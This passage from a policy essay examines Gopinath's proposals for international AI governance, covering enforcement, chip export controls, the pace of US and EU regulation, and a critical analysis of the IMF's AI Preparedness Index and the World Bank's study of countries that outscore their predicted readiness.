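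Bryson thinks that regulatory divergence can be useful, and that concentrating power makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulators. She would let the UN spread good practice but never make it a central enforcer. The history of the AI Act supports her. If the 2023 draft had become a world treaty, nearly 200 governments would have had to agree before anyone could add rules for general-purpose models or postpone duties that companies could not yet meet. This objection applies less to the principles Gopinath asked for in December 2023, since countries could still experiment with the details.

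Rules can also protect large companies, because a start-up has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of compliance, so it is natural to be suspicious when large companies ask for regulation. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained at a panel in October that his children's toys "are regulated more than the literal superintelligence I work on". But a patchwork of national rules also favours large firms, since they can afford lawyers in every country. A common set of rules with lighter duties for small firms, as in the AI Act, would probably be better for newcomers than either a patchwork or rules that impose the same duties on every firm.

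The objection that rivals may sign and then cheat is harder to answer. A country that ignores an AI agreement might gain a decisive military or economic lead, whereas one that ignores a climate target saves money. Some verification is possible because the largest data centres are visible from space. But estimates from satellite images are rough, as Epoch AI's was for the Huawei site, and the images cannot show what a model is learning.

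A commentary in Fortune (2026) proposes the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, as a better model than the climate agreements. Experts review each country's compliance, and countries that fail suffer mainly because foreign banks become wary of doing business there. The task force did not require a long treaty negotiation. A similar system for AI would supply the enforcement that Gopinath left out. But the threat works because countries need access to the dollar and to large Western banks, so it is hard to see how such a system could work for AI if the United States opposed it.

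According to the law firm Cooley, the EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places AI on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Developers that want European customers therefore have to comply even if their own governments never sign an international agreement.

Trade in chips raises the most serious conflict within Gopinath's programme. She wanted international institutions to promote the free flow of processors and data, and she supported public investment in AI but warned against protectionism. Yet in October 2022, over a year before her essay, the United States had imposed sweeping controls on sales of AI chips to China, fearing the chips would strengthen China's military. The controls have since become a subject of bargaining. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

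Open trade would help poorer countries, which was her main purpose. But if anyone can buy chips, governments lose one of their few ways to make a country keep to an AI agreement. Governments could compromise by selling freely to countries that accept common safety rules and inspections. That would serve most of the countries she was worried about, but it would also divide the world into members and outsiders, a form of the fragmentation she wanted to avoid. The free flow of data similarly conflicts with privacy, since the EU limits transfers of personal data to countries with weaker protection.

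### Whether rules can keep pace

In 2023 Gopinath asked policymakers to "move quickly on all fronts". AI has advanced rapidly since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by how long the tasks that a model can complete half the time would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so the figure is a poor guide to AI's abilities in fields such as surgery.

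The US Congress has not passed a law to regulate the most advanced AI models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), members have made three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

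If METR's trend continued, the length of tasks models can complete would double five times in the 18 months before those measures began, from 27 hours to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. The EU has postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk uses by nearly as long, from August 2026 to December 2027.

Duties such as keeping a surgeon in charge or reporting accidents stay relevant as models improve, but a list of dangerous capabilities or a test that a model must pass can be out of date before it takes effect. Legislators could fix the duties in law and let a regulator update the tests. The regulator would need enough skilled staff and the power to act between elections. Gopinath asked for better-trained supervisors in finance, but she did not propose an equivalent body for AI in general.

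## The IMF's role and its AI Preparedness Index

In her December 2023 essay, Gopinath proposed three tasks for international financial institutions (IFIs) such as the IMF and the World Bank. They should study AI's effects across the world, which the IMF can do through its surveillance of members' economies. They should give governments a forum to share policies that have worked. They should also advise countries on how to benefit from AI, including how to train workers and build digital infrastructure.

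Gopinath hoped that sharing good practice would build consensus and so help countries harmonise their rules. The IMF is well placed to share good practice on taxes, unemployment insurance and bank supervision, because it deals mainly with finance ministries and central banks. Those bodies seldom write the rules on privacy, misinformation or dangerous models.

The IMF has provided a forum for proposals on AI governance. At its annual meetings with the World Bank in October 2025, Singapore's president, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, called for a scientific body on AI safety modelled on the IPCC, as Gopinath had two years earlier, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025). Ministers and central bank governors from most of the world attended, but the meetings could not commit them to anything.

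The best-known result of the IMF's research on AI is its AI Preparedness Index (AIPI), which scores countries from 0 to 1 on how ready they are to adopt the technology. Eight researchers, not including Gopinath, proposed the index in January 2024 in *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a paper about AI and jobs. The paper carries the usual notice that it gives its authors' views, not IMF policy. In June 2024 the IMF put scores for 174 economies on a public dashboard, which Melina (2024) announced in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*.

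### How Gopinath used it

Gopinath cited the index in her Geneva speech, a few weeks before the dashboard opened. According to the text on the IMF website, she said emerging markets and low-income countries were less prepared than advanced economies and should therefore prioritize education, digital skills and digital infrastructure. Almost a quarter of young people in emerging-market and middle-income countries were not in work, education or training. She held up Singapore as an example because it gives every adult training grants throughout their working life.

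Her order of priorities came from the research paper *Gen-AI*, which separates "foundational" preparedness (infrastructure and skills) from second-generation preparedness (innovation and regulation). Countries with weak foundations should work on those first, since a modern legal framework for digital business achieves little where few people can get online. Richer countries, which mostly have the foundations, should concentrate on innovation and regulation.

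The researchers supported this by comparing each part of the index with the share of workers in information and communications. In low-income countries, infrastructure and skills were strongly associated with a larger digital sector. In advanced economies, the strongest association was with regulation. These are only correlations, and a large digital sector may pay for better networks. Employment in the sector, which includes telephone companies, is also a poor measure of AI use. But the advice is sensible even without the statistics, and it is compatible with Gopinath's call for global principles, because a poor country could borrow its rules from elsewhere and spend its own money on schools and broadband.

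### How the index works

The IMF's methodology note *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* lists 29 entries in four dimensions, with data from eight organisations. Each dimension makes up a quarter of the score regardless of how many entries it has, so some entries count for much more than others.

| Dimension | Entries | Examples | Weight of each entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | 10 | Broadband subscriptions, cost of internet access, reliability of the post | 2.5% |
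| Human capital and labour market policies | 11 | Schooling, science graduates, retraining, flexible wages | 2.3% |
| Innovation and economic integration | 6 | Research spending, patents on frontier technologies, tariffs | 4.2% |
| Regulation and ethics | 2 | Whether laws adapt to digital business, quality of government | 12.5% |

The entries come in different units, so the researchers first convert each one to a scale from 0 to 1:

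score = (*x* − min) / (max − min)

Here *x* is the country's figure, and min and max are the lowest and highest figures in the sample. Suppose mobile subscriptions per 100 people range from 20 in the lowest country to 170 in the highest. A country with 95 subscriptions would score (95 − 20) / (170 − 20) = 0.5. The lowest country would score 0 even though it has some subscriptions, and the highest would score 1 even though it could still improve.

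The scores are therefore relative. If the leading country rose to 220 subscriptions, the country with 95 would fall from 0.5 to 0.38 even if its own number stayed the same. Ratios between scores can also mislead, since a country with 45 subscriptions scores 0.17, a third of 0.5, but has nearly half as many subscriptions as the country with 95.

The researchers then average the entries within each dimension, and average the four dimensions:

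AIPI = (infrastructure + human capital + innovation + regulation) / 4

Singapore has the highest score, 0.80. Slides on the IMF's *Responsible AI Readiness Index*, from a statistics forum in November 2024, break down the ten highest scores into parts worth up to 0.25 each. Singapore's parts are 0.21 for infrastructure, 0.20 for human capital, 0.18 for innovation and 0.22 for regulation, which add up to 0.81 because of rounding.

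The researchers weighted the entries equally. As a check, they also set the weights with principal component analysis, a statistical method based on how the entries vary together, and got equivalent results. This supports the equal weighting, but it doesn't show whether they picked the right entries.

Richer countries score higher on the index. *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026) gives averages of 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging markets and 0.32 for low-income countries. The Astana Times' *IMF Sheds Light on Global AI Trends* gives lower averages for the two poorer groups, about 0.4 and 0.26. Vota's figures fit the IMF's country scores better. *Beyond the AI Divide* (Mandon, 2025) reproduces those scores for 125 economies, of which the 31 advanced economies average 0.70 and the 12 that the World Bank classes as low-income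 average 0.28. The IMF's low-income group is much larger and includes somewhat richer countries, so its average should be higher than 0.28.

### What the index measures

The IMF cautions that the scores measure readiness to adopt AI, not leadership in inventing it. Because many entries record people's opinions, the IMF wants governments to use the index to find areas for improvement, not to rank countries. It also acknowledges that nobody yet knows which institutions an economy needs to make full use of AI.

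Some of the index's indicators are dated or reflect its designers' preferences. Countries score higher for having fixed telephone lines. They also score higher if individual firms set wages, although the IMF admits that centralised bargaining could help by encouraging employers to retrain their staff. Low tariffs raise a country's score too, which Mandon suggests may make China look weaker at innovation than it is.

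The regulation dimension is the least informative about Gopinath's main subject. One of its two entries is a World Economic Forum survey question on how well a country's laws adapt to digital business models. The other combines government effectiveness with "voice and accountability", roughly how far citizens can choose and criticise their rulers. A quarter of the total score therefore depends on perceptions of government in general, and passing an AI law does not directly raise a country's score. The IMF uses the latest year available, but its link for the survey question leads to data for 2017 to 2019, several years before ChatGPT.

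The presenters at the statistics forum made the same criticism and offered an alternative that uses 40 criteria to check for actual laws, policies and ethical guidelines in 175 countries. Of these countries, 48% scored zero on national AI laws and policies. A weakness of this alternative is that it relies on published documents, and a government may publish a strategy and then ignore it.

The IMF's index also does not cover compute, the market share of AI companies or electricity. IMF researchers address compute separately in *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), which models a country's gains from AI as the product of three things: how many of its jobs AI could affect, how prepared it is, and whether it has access to advanced hardware, data centres and foreign partners. In the paper's scenarios, AI raises world output by 1.3% to nearly 4% over ten years,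 and advanced economies gain up to twice as much as low-income ones.

When the researchers restrict poorer countries' access, the effect on growth becomes more than three times as large in the United States as in low-income countries. Better preparedness narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A government could address every weakness in its AIPI score and still be unable to buy the chips it needs. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI spreads, but they support Gopinath's view that poorer countries need processors as well as training.

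AI use can also differ from preparedness. Liu and Wang, whom Mandon cites, found that middle-income countries use generative AI more than the size of their economies would suggest. A person with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot even where the courts are slow and the post is unreliable. The index is meant to measure something closer to a country's ability to reorganise a hospital or a tax office around AI, which requires more than a phone and a connection.

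Taiwan produces most of the world's advanced chips, but it has had no overall score on the AI Preparedness Index since December 2024, when the IMF withdrew scores from economies that had data for less than a quarter of the entries in any dimension. Taiwan had too little data on digital infrastructure, probably because most of those figures come from UN bodies and it is not a UN member. Eight other economies, including Afghanistan and Uzbekistan, lost their scores because of gaps in other dimensions. The threshold is still generous, since a country can keep its score in a dimension even if three-quarters of the entries are missing.

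### Countries that score better than expected

Because the index follows national income so closely, a low score mostly tells a poor country that it is poor. Mandon, an economist at the World Bank, looked for countries that do better than their economies would predict. He measured each economy's complexity, meaning how varied and sophisticated its exports and research are, and fitted a straight line:

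predicted AIPI = *α* + *β* × complexity

He weighted countries by population and fitted separate lines for two overlapping groups of poorer countries. To count as an "overperformer", a country had to be above both its line and the typical score for its group: 0.7 for high-income countries, 0.5 for middle-income countries, and 0.4 for low-income and lower-middle-income countries combined.

Economic complexity explained about 70% of the worldwide variation in index scores. Mandon found 24 countries that overperformed their predicted scores, ten of them rich. Singapore scored 0.80 against a prediction of 0.66. The United States scored 0.77 but was not an overperformer, because its very complex economy gave it a predicted score of 0.80. The other 14 overperformers included China, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, India, Viet Nam and Ghana. Rwanda, which scored 0.44 against a predicted 0.39, was the only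 low-income country among the 24.

The method gives a government such as Rwanda's a more useful comparison than Singapore, but it is much weaker as evidence about which policies work. In the World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice*, Mandon writes that regulation and ethics is the main driver of overperformance at every income level. He advises poorer countries to "start with governance, not infrastructure", which is almost the opposite of what Gopinath told her audience in Geneva.

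Mandon's paper does not establish this. It shows that regulation makes up the largest part of the overperformers' scores in the poorest group (30%) and the richest (28%). In the upper-middle-income group, digital infrastructure is the largest part (29%), and regulation makes up 24.5%. A large share also does not show that regulation caused the overperformance. In the slides from the statistics forum, regulation is the largest part of all ten of the highest scores, including that of the United States, which is not an overperformer. Mandon adds in the summary that overperformers beat other countries on regulation even after he allows for complexity. This is better evidence, but it still concerns the general quality of government. The index could not capture the offices for responsible AI that Ghana and Rwanda set up, which he cites as proof that governance can come first.

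Several of the policies he credits also came too late to explain a score for 2023. Malaysia issued its AI ethics guidelines in September 2024 and opened a national AI office that December, and Kazakhstan's AI plan begins in 2024.

History may explain more. Mandon tested 67 possible long-run influences on the index and found that the most reliable predictor was life expectancy in 1960, followed by how long a country had been open to trade. Oil may partly explain Kazakhstan's place. The country exports mostly oil, gas and minerals, which makes its economy look simple and lowers its predicted score, but these exports also bring in money for networks and schools. An appendix table mistakenly marks Brazil and Kenya as overperformers, though both score below their predictions, and leaves out China and India.

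Gopinath's order of priorities seems better for a country where many people are offline. But the two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a small regulator costs very little compared with a national broadband network.

### How the IMF has used it since

Georgieva has continued to cite the index since Gopinath left. In October 2025 she told civil society groups that "where the world is falling shortest is on regulation and ethics", as Shalal (2025) reported in *IMF’s Georgieva says countries lack regulatory, ethical foundation for AI*. The index cannot show which area the world neglects most, because each score measures a country's distance from the best and worst performers, not from an adequate standard. She may well be right, though, given how many countries have no AI law or policy.

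She also said that the gap in readiness between rich and poor countries was growing. The index cannot be used to confirm this because it covers only one date. The IMF's note describes countries as of 2023, and the latest revision it records, in December 2024, withdrew scores without adding newer data.

At a press briefing during the same meetings, Georgieva said that people without electricity or internet access "cannot be part of the AI revolution", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. This agrees with Gopinath's advice, although the index covers internet access but not electricity.

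In October 2026, Georgieva used the index to say that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure" than low-income countries. The gap is large, but the figure is a ratio of relative scores, so advanced economies do not necessarily have three times as many connections or servers. She also called for more energy infrastructure, and for subsidies and guarantees to attract private money into AI infrastructure in sub-Saharan Africa.

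In the same article she promised that the IMF would offer policy advice, training for officials and, when necessary, loans "within our core macroeconomic mandate". That mandate allows for most of the economic advice Gopinath wanted the IMF to give, but hardly for harmonising countries' AI rules.
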